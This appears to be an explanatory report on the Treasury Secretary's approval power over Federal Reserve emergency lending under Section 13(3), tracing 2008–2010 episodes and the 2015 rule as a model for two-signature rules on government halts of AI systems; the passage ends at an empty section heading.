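# Treasury approval of Federal Reserve emergency lending as a model for two-signature rules on AI halts

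## The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the idea of a second signature

The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States, and one of its jobs is to lend when other lenders pull back in a financial panic. It ordinarily lends to banks, but Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also lets it lend to other businesses and markets in an emergency. Since 2010, it has needed prior approval from the Secretary of the Treasury, a member of the President's cabinet, to open a program under that section. Anyone designing a power to halt a dangerous AI system must similarly decide whether one official can order the halt alone or needs a second official's consent.

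### Lending in a panic

A lender of last resort lends to sound borrowers that are short of cash when private lenders have stopped lending. For example, a finance company might own $100 million of car loans that its customers will repay in full over five years. It paid for them with $10 million from shareholders and $90 million that it borrows for ninety days at a time. Normally it repays each batch of lenders by borrowing from the next, which is called rolling over the debt. Then a large firm elsewhere fails, and the company's lenders get scared and stop renewing their loans.

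The company now owes $90 million within weeks, but its car loans will take years to be repaid. If it sells them in a hurry while every other firm in its position does the same, it may get only $80 million and fail, even though its customers were all paying on time. The forced sale also lowers the price of car loans that other firms hold, so the trouble spreads. A central bank can stop this by lending the company $90 million and taking the car loans as collateral, which is property the lender may keep if the borrower defaults. As the customers pay, the company repays the central bank with interest.

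The loan looks much worse if the customers will only ever repay $85 million. The company is then insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns, and the central bank's $90 million mostly rescues the company's earlier lenders at public risk. The Federal Reserve's tools suit a shortage of cash but not a shortage of net worth, according to *Federal Reserve*, a March 2020 review of emergency lending by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. In a panic, a solvent company and an insolvent one look alike from outside because nobody trusts the market price of car loans, and officials may have a weekend to decide which one they face.

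For most of the nineteenth century the United States had no institution that could do this. The Supreme Court described the result in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a ruling on the removal of Federal Reserve officials. In 1907 a failed attempt to corner the copper market brought down two banks, and the contagion then brought down about 2,000 firms and 130 banks. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later.

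### The Board and the Treasury

The Federal Reserve has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which the commercial banks in each region own. The Board writes the rules for lending and the Reserve Banks make the loans, as the St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* (2021) sets out. A separate committee decides monetary policy, including interest rates, and has no part in emergency lending. The Treasury is the government's finance ministry. It collects taxes, pays the bills and borrows to cover any shortfall.

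The President appoints the heads of both the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, with the Senate's consent. President Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell as the Federal Reserve's chair in May 2026. The Board's seven governors serve staggered terms of fourteen years, and the President may remove one only "for cause". The Treasury Secretary has no such protection. On the day it decided *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President must be able to dismiss senior executive officers at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far.

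The strength of "for cause" protection is still in dispute. Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Board. The Court kept her in office by five votes to four because she had received no proper notice or chance to respond. It held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold but declined to define it further. The White House then convened a committee to consider the allegation and set a closed hearing for December 14, 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Her lawyers replied in November that she would not appear, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

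Congress put the Board at this distance because a government, as a large borrower, gains directly from low interest rates, and voters tend to enjoy the boom before they feel the inflation. The Supreme Court traced this concern to Alexander Hamilton, who thought that the mere suspicion of political control would damage a national bank's credit. This argument is about monetary policy, though, and only partly applies to emergency lending. A decision to lend to car-finance companies and not to shipyards looks much like public spending, which elected officials usually control. Much of the case for giving the Treasury a say is based on that resemblance.

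The two institutions also use different money. The Treasury can spend only what Congress has appropriated or placed in a fund for its use. The Federal Reserve creates the money it lends, and the Congressional Research Service calls its capacity to fund emergency programs virtually unlimited. The Treasury neither makes nor funds these loans, but it has a stake in them because the Federal Reserve hands it its profits. A loss shrinks that payment and so still reaches the public.

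The separation came after the Federal Reserve's founding. The original Act gave the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ex officio seats on the seven-member Board, as Hackley (1970) describes in *Should the Composition of the Board of Governors be Changed*. The Secretary chaired the Board, which met in the Treasury building. Federal Reserve History's *Banking Act of 1935* dates the separation to that statute, after which both officials left the Board in 1936 and the staff moved to new offices on Constitution Avenue the following year.

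### Section 13(3) before 2008

The law limits whom the Federal Reserve may ordinarily lend to, what collateral it may accept and how long a loan may run. Section 13(3) loosens the limits on who may borrow the most. In "unusual and exigent circumstances", it allows the Federal Reserve to lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation". The provision originally set three main conditions: at least five members of the Board had to vote for the lending, and the borrower had to post acceptable collateral and show that it could not get adequate credit elsewhere.

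The power dates from the worst of the Depression, when thousands of banks had failed and those still open were turning away sound customers. On July 9, 1932, Charles Hamlin, a member of the Board, wrote to Senator Carter Glass that he believed, but could not prove, that many merchants with good collateral were unable to borrow. Wheelock quotes the letter in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*. The power became law twelve days later. Congress had included it in a highway construction bill, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Lender of More Than Last Resort*.

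The Board activated the authority for six months at a time until July 1936, and over those four years the Reserve Banks made only 123 loans, worth $1.5 million in all. The average loan was about $12,000 and the largest was $300,000. Wheelock gives two likely reasons for the low volume: the Federal Reserve charged more on these loans than it charged banks, and in 1933 and 1934 Congress gave businesses other ways to borrow from it on better terms. The borrowers were mostly small firms in places where bank credit had become scarce, which fits Sastry's (2018) conclusion from the legislative history that the framers had individuals and nonfinancial businesses in mind, and not just a weakened financial sector.

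The Treasury Secretary still chaired the Federal Reserve Board when it first used its emergency lending power under Section 13(3). The Treasury therefore had a vote on every authorization but no veto, because five other members could approve one without the Secretary. After 1936 the Treasury had no vote, and the statute gave it no formal part in this lending for the next seventy-four years.

For most of that time there was no lending to take part in. The Board activated the paragraph in 1966 and 1969 in case savings institutions and some banks needed credit, but made no loans. No nonbank borrower received credit under it between 1936 and 2008. *The History of a Powerful Paragraph* (Fettig, 2008) lists several requests for Federal Reserve money during those years. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted help for the Penn Central railroad, but the request stalled in Congress. In 1975, when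 New York City was nearly out of money, Federal Reserve officials cautioned against lending to it. In 1991 the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, asked Congress for a $25 billion loan from the Federal Reserve to the insurance fund. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan testified against the loan, the Treasury pressed for it anyway, and Congress refused.

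In these episodes, an administration that wanted the central bank to lend had to persuade either the Federal Reserve or Congress, because it could not order the loans. Also in 1991, a congressional amendment to Section 13(3) made it easier to lend to nonbank firms in an emergency. The Federal Reserve used the section in 2008 to lend on a vastly larger scale, including to rescue single firms. Anger over those rescues led Congress in 2010 to require the Treasury's approval for lending under Section 13(3).

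### How an emergency program works

A facility is a lending program with published terms, open to a class of borrowers. In some facilities, a Reserve Bank lends to those borrowers directly. Others need to buy debts, which fits awkwardly with a statutory paragraph about lending. For these, the Federal Reserve sets up a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that holds the facility's loans or securities. The Reserve Bank lends money to the vehicle, which buys the debts.

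The Treasury can put money into the vehicle too, as a backstop, meaning a pledge to absorb losses before the Federal Reserve bears any. Suppose the Treasury contributes $10 billion and a Reserve Bank lends $90 billion, so that the vehicle can buy $100 billion of company debt. If $4 billion of the debt goes bad, the Treasury loses $4 billion and the Reserve Bank gets all its money back. If $12 billion goes bad, the Treasury loses its full $10 billion and the Reserve Bank loses $2 billion. The federal government bears the loss either way, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but the backstop determines which institution has to answer for it.

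Since 2020 the money for backstops has come through the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury fund that Congress created in 1934 for currency operations.

### Four kinds of say

When a law gives a second official "a role" in a decision, the phrase can mean at least four things, with very different results under pressure. Suppose the Board votes on a Sunday evening to open a $50 billion facility for finance companies like the one with the car loans, and wants to start lending at nine on Monday morning. The Treasury Secretary thinks the interest rate is too low.

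Under a duty of consultation, the Board must ask for the Treasury Secretary's view but need not follow it. It can call her, hear her out, and still open the lending facility at nine with the rate unchanged. Her influence depends on her arguments and her standing.

If the Board needs the Treasury secretary's approval, as the 2010 law requires, it cannot lawfully make a loan until she agrees. Her absence can block a loan just as her refusal can. If she is on a plane and nobody else may sign for her, the finance companies start to default at nine o'clock. And because the Board needs her signature by morning, she can demand something in return, perhaps a higher rate, or perhaps something unrelated to the facility.

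Under a confirmation rule, the Treasury Secretary decides after lending has started. Suppose the facility opens at nine and lapses unless she consents within seven days, and by Thursday the Reserve Banks have lent $8 billion. If she refuses or lets the week run out, new lending stops, but the $8 billion stays out until the loans fall due. Confirmation thus preserves the Board's speed, but some of what happens in the first week can't be undone. That drawback may be modest for a ninety-day loan against good collateral, but other actions are harder to reverse.

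Direction is the power to order the Board to act. The Secretary could make the Board open the facility, at a rate she chose, even after it had voted against any lending. In the other three versions she can only respond to a plan the Board has already made. The power of approval, for example, lets her block a loan but not order one.

Control over money can blur the distinction between consultation and approval. If the Board is unwilling to lend without protection against loss, a Secretary whom it need only consult, but who controls that backstop, may hold something close to a veto. Conversely, a legal requirement for the Secretary's approval can be a weak check if no Secretary would dare refuse in the middle of a panic.

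### The two-signature rule

Under a two-signature rule, also called a dual-key rule, an action requires the consent of two separate office-holders. The term "dual-key" comes from jointly controlled weapons. Around 1960, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

A two-signature rule requires consent from two different offices. Section 13(3) meets this requirement because the Treasury must approve the Board's emergency lending. The five Board votes it also requires would not be enough on their own, since all five voters belong to one body with the same staff and the same information. A two-signature rule also favors inaction. A missing signature prevents a missile launch or a loan, but when the signatures are needed to halt an AI system, it leaves the system running.

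A halt order is a binding instruction to stop or restrict the training, release or operation of an AI system. Letting one official issue it alone may lead to a wrongful halt, where the danger is not real or does not justify the order. The official might act by mistake or to hurt a company that has displeased the government. Requiring a second signature may lead to a missed halt, because the second official could hesitate, be out of reach or ask for something in return while a real danger grows. The question is whether a halt order should need a second signature and, if so, whether the signature should come before or after the halt.

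## The Treasury's say before the law required it, 2008 to 2010

In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent hundreds of billions of dollars under Section 13(3), which did not yet give the Treasury a vote or veto. The Treasury Secretary still publicly backed the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG, and the economist Laurence Ball argues that the Secretary also decided to let Lehman Brothers fail. Because the Treasury already had this informal influence, a formal approval rule can add only what that influence lacked.

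Lending under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of it went through broad facilities, but the Federal Reserve also gave tailored help to four firms it considered too big to fail, including Bear Stearns and AIG. The borrowers repaid everything with interest, and the Federal Reserve made more than $30 billion. In 2008, however, officials could not be sure of repayment and had to consider who would be responsible for a loss.

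### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was an investment bank that dealt heavily in mortgage securities and paid for them with short-term borrowing. In March 2008 its lenders stopped lending to it. Over the weekend of March 15 and 16, the larger bank JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend up to $30 billion against the assets hardest to sell. Bear's shareholders objected to the price of $2 a share, and a week later the banks settled on $10. The Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns* recounts that the Federal Reserve used the renegotiation to make JPMorgan take the first $1 billion of any loss. That left the New York Fed with $29 billion at risk.

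In a March 17 letter to Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson (2008) supported the loan as "appropriate and in the government's interest". He acknowledged that the New York Fed would treat any loss as an expense that "may reduce the net earnings" it paid to the Treasury. Two weeks later CNBC reported on the letter, and the finance blog Calculated Risk (2008) relayed the report in *Treasury Agrees to Absorb any Losses to the Fed from Bear Stearns* as an agreement that the Federal Reserve could bill the Treasury for losses.

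Paulson had not promised that the Treasury would cover the New York Fed's losses. Suppose the New York Fed earned $10 billion in a year and lost $12 billion on Bear's assets. Under the letter, it would pay the Treasury nothing that year and absorb the remaining $2 billion itself, just as it would have without the letter. Had Paulson promised to cover losses, the Treasury would have had to find the $2 billion, and Congress had appropriated no money for that.

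The letter linked the Secretary to the loan, which mattered to the Fed because it had just done something it had not done since the 1930s. But Paulson signed the letter the day after the deal, and the loan's legality never depended on it. At a U.S. Senate hearing that April, one senator said the New York Fed had acted with the "support and approval" of the Board and the Treasury, as though the law had required both.

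It was also unclear who had to account for the Treasury's part. On March 26 Max Baucus and Charles Grassley, the leading senators on the Finance Committee, asked for the details of the arrangement. Their letter went to Paulson, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Geithner and the chief executives of both banks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paulson warns Wall Street of new oversight*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Treasury Department Responds to Baucus/Grassley Letter on Bear Stearns* (2008) records that all five agreed to respond. The senators had to write to everyone involved because no statute made any one of them responsible for the Treasury's support.

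### AIG

Six months later the insurer American International Group (AIG) ran out of cash. On September 16 the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that the New York Fed would lend it up to $85 billion "with the full support of the Treasury Department". AIG had two years to repay, at an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark for loans between banks. It pledged all its assets as collateral, and the government took 79.9 percent of its shares and the right to veto dividends.

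Paulson again put his support in writing, in a letter to Geithner dated October 8, three weeks after the Board had authorized the loan (Paulson 2008). He wrote that the loan had been necessary and repeated the earlier sentence about losses almost word for word. Under an approval rule, the New York Fed could not have lent any money in those three weeks unless he had already consented in some form.

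Barney Frank described Bernanke's request for a meeting with congressional leaders at a February 2009 hearing of the House Financial Services Committee, which Frank chaired (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009). Bernanke, accompanied by Paulson, told the leaders that the Federal Reserve intended to lend AIG $80 billion with the administration's full support. Frank asked whether Bernanke had $80 billion. "Well, we have $800 billion," he replied. Frank told the hearing that the emergency lending power had surprised him, although he had sat on the committee for years. Paulson's presence gave the loan the backing of an elected administration, but Congress had no decision to make, and the law did not require Bernanke to bring him.

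The Treasury's position changed that autumn, when Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a rescue fund for firms whose losses had reduced their net worth. On November 10 the Federal Reserve (2008) and the Treasury announced a new plan for AIG in which the Treasury would buy $40 billion of newly issued shares. The plan now needed the Secretary's agreement because only he could supply that money.

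### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 a.m. on Monday, September 15, the day before the AIG loan. A sale to the British bank Barclays had fallen through on Sunday, and the Federal Reserve did not lend the money that might have kept Lehman open. The reason is still disputed, and it matters here because one explanation is that someone vetoed the loan without the legal right to do so.

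Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, argues that Paulson was the main decision-maker. Paulson traveled to New York on Friday, September 12, and took charge of the negotiations at the New York Fed. Geithner and the other officials there deferred to him, while Bernanke stayed in Washington and received reports. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns and the government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he ruled out help for Lehman, explaining, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball (2018), in *Who Decided that Lehman Should Fail?*, reaches the same conclusion and stresses that the law gave Federal Reserve officials sole authority.

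Bernanke has said that the law prevented him from saving Lehman. Section 13(3) required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank" that made it. In a 2009 speech he said that Lehman's collateral "fell well short" of what a large enough loan would have needed. The next year he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he could have saved the firm only by breaking the law. He repeated the point about collateral in his 2015 memoir.

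Ball checks this against Lehman's balance sheet. At realistic values, the firm had about $570 billion of assets and owed about the same amount. Of that debt, $115 billion was unsecured and not due for at least a year. In the worst imaginable run, Lehman would have had to repay the other $455 billion at once, and it could have pledged its $570 billion of assets to borrow that amount. Ball estimates that it would have needed about $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months. It held at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, an existing program for large securities firms, accepted as collateral.

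These margins depend on what the assets were worth to a cautious lender. If the New York Fed had marked down Lehman's assets by more than about a fifth, the worst-case loan would not have been fully secured. The smaller loan would have remained fully secured after a markdown of almost a third. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether officials had authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Ball's own range for Lehman's net worth runs from minus $2 billion to plus $13 billion, so the first doubt is reasonable. On the second, he points out that in 2008 Section 13(3) did not require a borrower to be solvent. It required security that satisfied the Reserve Bank, which left much of the legal question to the people deciding whether to lend.

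The timing of Bernanke's explanation is harder to defend. Ball found little discussion of Lehman's collateral in the records from before the bankruptcy, and none of any legal bar under Section 13(3). Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to protect themselves. He first mentioned inadequate collateral in a speech on October 7. He later said he regretted not being more straightforward in the earlier testimony. When the commission asked him for the dollar size of the shortfall, he did not answer. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, testified that officials had never seriously considered a loan to Lehman's parent company.

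The New York Fed also refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, and it let the New York subsidiary pledge only assets it had held the previous Friday. A week later, it opened the facility to the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

All this makes it unlikely that a calculation about collateral decided the matter that weekend. It is weaker evidence that Paulson exercised a veto, which would mean he stopped officials who would otherwise have lent. Ball shows that officials deferred to Paulson, but not that they would have lent if he had stayed in Washington. They also underestimated the damage, as he did, and may simply have agreed with him. The Federal Reserve lent to Bear Stearns and AIG with the Treasury's support and did not lend to Lehman, which lacked that support, but this pattern is consistent both with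 a veto and with the two institutions judging each case the same way.

If Ball is right, Paulson's veto came from his personality. Kling's *Paulson, Bernanke, and Lehman, continued* quotes Ball's description of Paulson as "a highly assertive person who often told others what to do" and Bernanke as the opposite. With a milder Secretary or a more stubborn chairman, the decision might have been different under the same law. An AI law that let one official order a halt alone would have this weakness too, since a more forceful colleague with no formal role could talk that official out of it without leaving a record. Bernanke, however, maintains that the Federal Reserve could not have lent even with Paulson's approval, which would mean that there was no veto.

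An approval rule would probably not have saved Lehman. On Ball's account, Paulson would have refused to sign, and on Bernanke's, the loan would still have lacked security. But the rule would have made it easier to tell which account was right. If the Board had voted to lend and asked for approval, Paulson would have had to defend a refusal. Without such a vote, Bernanke could not have suggested later that the Treasury had blocked the loan.

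### The agreement of March 2009

Geithner replaced Paulson as Treasury Secretary in January 2009. On March 23 his department and the Federal Reserve set out how they would divide the work, in the Federal Reserve and Treasury Department's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Preserving Financial and Monetary Stability* (2009). They agreed on four points:

- They would cooperate closely in the crisis for as long as conditions remained unusual and exigent.
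- The Federal Reserve would lend against good collateral and try to improve credit conditions broadly, without steering credit to narrow sectors or classes of borrowers. Decisions to steer credit belonged to "the fiscal authorities", meaning the Treasury and Congress.
- Emergency lending must not limit the Federal Reserve's freedom to set monetary policy.
- Congress should create a legal process for winding down large failing financial firms and should define the Federal Reserve's part in it.

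The Treasury also said it would try in the longer term to take the Maiden Lane facilities off the Federal Reserve's books. These facilities held assets from the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues. Bernanke presented the same four points as settled principles in a speech on April 3 (Federal Reserve 2009).

In the agreement, the Federal Reserve conceded in writing that choosing which borrowers get public credit is not its job, although the agreement created no procedure for consent and neither side could have enforced it. That concession supports a Treasury veto over loans to single firms more strongly than a veto over broad facilities, which the two institutions treated as the Federal Reserve's proper role.

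In practice they were already running one broad facility together, the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF), which began operating that same month. The New York Fed lent to investors who bought securities backed by debts such as car loans and credit-card balances, and took the securities as collateral. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the Treasury had pledged $20 billion from the rescue fund to cover losses if investors defaulted and the securities were worth less than the loans. The Board had authorized up to $200 billion of loans, so the pledge covered a tenth of the maximum.

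Investors borrowed far less than either institution had expected. They took 2,152 loans worth $71.1 billion, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Market Support Programs*, although the Federal Reserve had been prepared to lend up to $1 trillion. When the program closed to new loans in June 2010, $43 billion was outstanding. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury then cut the pledge to $4.3 billion, again a tenth of the lending (Federal Reserve 2010). The program lost nothing, and the Treasury received 90 percent of the $745.7 million in accumulated fees and income.

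Because the Federal Reserve wanted this backstop, the Treasury had a real say without any change to Section 13(3). The Treasury used the same kind of leverage on a larger scale in 2020. A legal approval rule also applies to facilities that need no Treasury money.

### From "prior written approval" to "prior approval"

In June 2009 the Treasury's white paper *Financial Regulatory Reform* proposed revising the emergency lending power to improve accountability, including by requiring the Secretary's prior written approval. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Administration Releases Its Plan for Strengthening Financial System Stability and Regulation*, singled out this requirement as a new check on the Federal Reserve.

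The legislative draft followed in July. The Treasury Department's *Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management* consists of one amendment to Section 13(3), which inserts "and upon the prior written approval of the Secretary of the Treasury" after the words "five members". The Board could still have made a loan like the one for Bear Stearns if the Secretary approved it in writing first.

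Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, which ended loans to single firms and confined the power to programs or facilities with "broad-based eligibility". The Act also barred the Board from establishing any such program without the Secretary's "prior approval", as Long describes in *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*. That sentence omits the word "written", which was in the Treasury's draft, so it doesn't specify what form the approval must take. The draft would have required the Secretary's consent for any loan under the section, including a rescue, whereas the Act requires it for opening a broad program and makes a rescue of one firm unlawful even if the Secretary agrees.

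The Federal Reserve had defended its independence most firmly over these broad programs. Kohn (2009), then the Board's vice chairman, made its case to a House subcommittee on July 9 in *Federal Reserve independence*. He called the broad facilities an extension of monetary policy because they lowered interest rates and unfroze markets, and said the Federal Reserve should "remain independent in making policy decisions regarding these facilities". He called loans to single firms "markedly different", and the Federal Reserve had not objected when Congress let the GAO audit them.

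Kohn was arguing against wider audits and took no position on Treasury approval, but his reasoning counts against that too. An auditor can only criticize a facility after the fact, whereas a Secretary with a veto can stop it from opening. If fear of an audit might sway the Board's decisions, as he warned, needing the Secretary's signature could sway them more. But Kohn also called TALF "a joint Treasury-Federal Reserve initiative" and did not suggest that the partnership had compromised anyone. He may have seen a difference between a partner the Federal Reserve had chosen and one the law imposed on it.

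Others worried about the Treasury's influence without criticizing this clause. At a July 21 hearing, published in the House Financial Services Committee's *Monetary Policy and the State of the Economy* (2010), the senior Republican, Spencer Bachus, criticized the administration's plan to have the Federal Reserve oversee the largest financial firms. He warned against an overextended central bank "subject to potential political interference". Thomas Cooley, dean of the business school NYU Stern, told a House subcommittee that this new role would tie the Federal Reserve more closely to the Treasury and threaten its independence. Neither man explained why the administration wanted both a stronger Federal Reserve and a veto over its lending. The most likely reason is that members of Congress who were angry about AIG would accept a powerful central bank more readily if a cabinet officer had to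 answer for its rescues.

Some critics saw little value in the Secretary's involvement. A Cato Institute commentary criticized Bernanke for choosing which nonbank borrowers received credit, and said that consulting Treasury secretaries and congressional leaders was no substitute for an appropriation. That objection still applies now that the Secretary must approve the lending, because approval adds a second executive decision to the Board's but Congress still doesn't vote on the loan.

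Later critics of the Act have mostly attacked the ban on helping single firms. In *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis* (2016), Walker, a retired banking lawyer, argues that the ban removed the power that had stopped the panic in 2008. He quotes Geithner, whose department had drafted the approval clause, as saying that the Act's biggest problem was too little "emergency bailout authority". He also quotes Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the crisis, as wanting tighter rules on the Federal Reserve. Geithner's complaint is compatible with the clause he proposed, since he wanted the President and senior financial officials to hold broad emergency powers.

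Before the Act, Paulson could endorse one loan the day after the deal and another three weeks after the Board's vote, and he could take charge of the Lehman negotiations with no formal role in the decision. His support was a political understanding that either side could have abandoned. Since July 2010 the Secretary's consent has been a legal condition, so senators who want to know why the Treasury agreed to a facility have a single official to ask. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a refusal, because the Secretary can tell the Board privately that a request would fail. If the Board then never asks, the Secretary has no refusal to defend.

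## What the Treasury Secretary's approval covers

A 2015 Federal Reserve rule requires the Treasury Secretary's approval both to open an emergency lending program under Section 13(3) and to keep one open beyond its first year. The Secretary has no formal say over a program's terms or its early closure. The Secretary also cannot veto the Federal Reserve's other kinds of lending, so in some emergencies the Federal Reserve can avoid the second signature by using a different power.

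### From the Board's vote to the last loan

If the Board wants to open a $50 billion facility for finance companies whose lenders have stopped renewing their loans, it must first find that circumstances are "unusual and exigent". The statute does not define the phrase, and the Board has read it broadly. In 1966 it activated the power for savings institutions even though nobody expected the financial system to collapse, according to *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021), a critique of the current law by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group. The Secretary takes no part in the finding, but a Secretary who doubts that there is an emergency can refuse to approve the facility.

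At least five of the Board's seven members must vote for the lending. The exceptions are in the U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers*, which lists what the Board may do. If fewer than five members are in office, all of them must vote in favor. Between 1936 and November 2017, the Board had fewer than five members only a few times, and never fewer than four, according to the Federal Register (2017).

Another exception covers governors who cannot be reached. As few as two can authorize the lending if they are the only ones available and both agree. They must find that the borrower can't get adequate credit elsewhere, that the loan is needed to prevent or limit serious harm to the economy or the financial system, and that the decision cannot wait. They must also have tried every available means of contacting their colleagues. They record these findings in writing and send copies to the absent governors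 and to the chairmen of the two congressional banking committees. Any loan made this way must be repayable on the Board's demand, so governors who missed the vote can later help call the money back.

Under the amended Section 13(3), the Board "may not establish any program or facility" without the Treasury Secretary's prior approval. The Federal Reserve (2015) repeated this requirement in its rule for applying the new limits. Neither text gives the Secretary a deadline or requires her to explain her answer.

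A facility approved by the Treasury Secretary must still meet the other limits Congress set in 2010. It must have broad-based eligibility, which under the rule means serving an identifiable market or sector and having at least five eligible borrowers. It cannot lend to insolvent borrowers, including any that have generally failed to pay their undisputed debts over the previous ninety days. A facility for every finance company with sound car loans could meet these tests, but one drafted so that only three troubled companies qualified could not.

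The Board added the minimum of five because Senator David Vitter and other critics in Congress worried that the draft rule would let it rescue two failing firms by putting them in one program. Yellen (2015), who then chaired the Federal Reserve, explained the change in a letter to Vitter. The final rule also bars a facility designed to save any number of specific firms from bankruptcy. That ban probably matters more than the minimum, because the rule leaves unclear when the five borrowers must be eligible. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation observes that the minimum may have little practical effect if five borrowers need only qualify at some point in the facility's life.

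Within seven days of authorizing the lending, the Board must report to its oversight committees in the Senate and House. The report must cover the justification, the recipients, the amounts, the collateral and the expected cost to taxpayers, but it does not have to include the Secretary's reasons for agreeing. The Board must update the financial details every thirty days. The rule also requires the Board to publish a description of the facility within the same seven days. The public normally learns the borrowers' names a year after the Board ends the facility's authorization.

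Congress receives the report but does not vote on the facility. One commenter on the draft rule wanted the Board to seek a joint resolution of Congress before lending. The Federal Reserve declined, noting that Congress had imposed a similar requirement on certain emergency actions by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) but had chosen not to impose it here. So Congress considered a legislative vote as a check on emergency finance in 2010, and for Section 13(3) it chose the Treasury Secretary's consent instead.

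New lending must stop within one year of the first loan unless the facility is extended. Each extension can last up to a year and requires five governors to find that the emergency continues and the Secretary to approve. Loans already made remain outstanding until they fall due. If the finance-company facility made its first loan in March 2026 and its last in March 2027, a three-year loan made on the final day would run until 2030.

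The one-year limit comes from the Board's rule. The statute requires only that programs end in "a timely and orderly fashion". The Board's first draft had no fixed limit, and Yellen's letter lists the limit among the changes made in response to comments. The Secretary's power over extensions therefore depends partly on the Board's own regulation. The Board must consult the Secretary about its emergency lending rules but does not need her consent, so a later Board could try to remove the requirement for her approval of extensions over her objection. She could reply that a facility she approved for one year becomes a new facility in its second, and that the statute then requires her approval again.

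The Board needs the Secretary's approval to open a facility but not to close one. It must review each facility at least every six months and may end it at any time, even if the Secretary wants the lending to continue.

### Ordering, shaping and withdrawing

The Secretary cannot order the Board to start a program, because Section 13(3) provides only that the Board "may authorize" lending. Congress left this unchanged in March 2020, when it gave the Treasury at least $454 billion to support Federal Reserve lending. It told the Treasury to seek programs for businesses, states and cities, but the Federal Reserve still had to agree to create them.

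Under the rule, the Board also formally sets the terms of borrowing, including the interest rate, fees and eligibility conditions. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that this division of authority means little in practice, because the Secretary can withhold approval over any feature she dislikes and the Federal Reserve is unlikely to abandon a proposal in a crisis over a disagreement about terms. In the Committee's view, the approval requirement lets her "dictate the design, terms or duration" of a facility.

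The Secretary's power to withhold approval doesn't seem to let her dictate a lending facility's terms. Suppose the Board wants to charge finance companies one percentage point above the normal market rate and the Secretary insists on three. If she holds out, the Board must choose between an expensive facility and none. But she must also choose between a cheap facility and none, and if the companies fail, she will have blocked loans that might have saved them. Whoever can better tolerate having no facility has the advantage. The Secretary can demand a great deal if she dislikes the whole program, but she may have to settle for very little if she is as frightened as the Board.

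The Committee's evidence from 2020 doesn't settle the matter. The Committee describes detailed rules on which borrowers and debts qualified for the pandemic facilities, attributes them to the Treasury, the Federal Reserve "or both", and complains that outsiders could not tell which institution was responsible. That is a reasonable complaint about accountability, but it also means the Committee could not show that the Secretary dictated the rules.

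It is less clear whether the Secretary can withdraw approval once lending has begun. The Board may not "establish" a program without her approval, and establishing something is ordinarily a single event. The Treasury's 2009 draft required the Secretary's consent for the Board to authorize the lending itself, which would have supported a continuing veto somewhat better. Under the enacted wording, a Secretary who changes her mind in the fourth month probably has to wait until the facility needs an extension. Similarly, the Senate can refuse to confirm a governor but cannot take back its consent a year later.

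The Committee takes a broader view of approval, as something closer to a continuing power. Discussing Secretary Steven Mnuchin's refusal in November 2020 to let several facilities continue, it reasons that "the power to approve includes the power to disapprove" and concludes that he could terminate them. The Secretary does have both powers before making a decision, but it does not follow that the Secretary can reverse an approval on which the Board has already acted. As the Committee notes, those facilities were due to expire at the end of the year, so Mnuchin could end them by declining to extend them. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether a Secretary can terminate a facility with months left to run.

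A careful Secretary could avoid the dispute by attaching conditions at the start. She might approve the finance-company facility for only three months, or reserve the right to withdraw her consent if losses pass $1 billion. The statute does not mention conditional approval, and a court might not enforce every condition. Still, the Board would have to accept her terms or keep negotiating while the companies ran out of cash. With three-month approvals, the Board would need her consent four times a year to keep the facility open.

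### Lending that needs no approval

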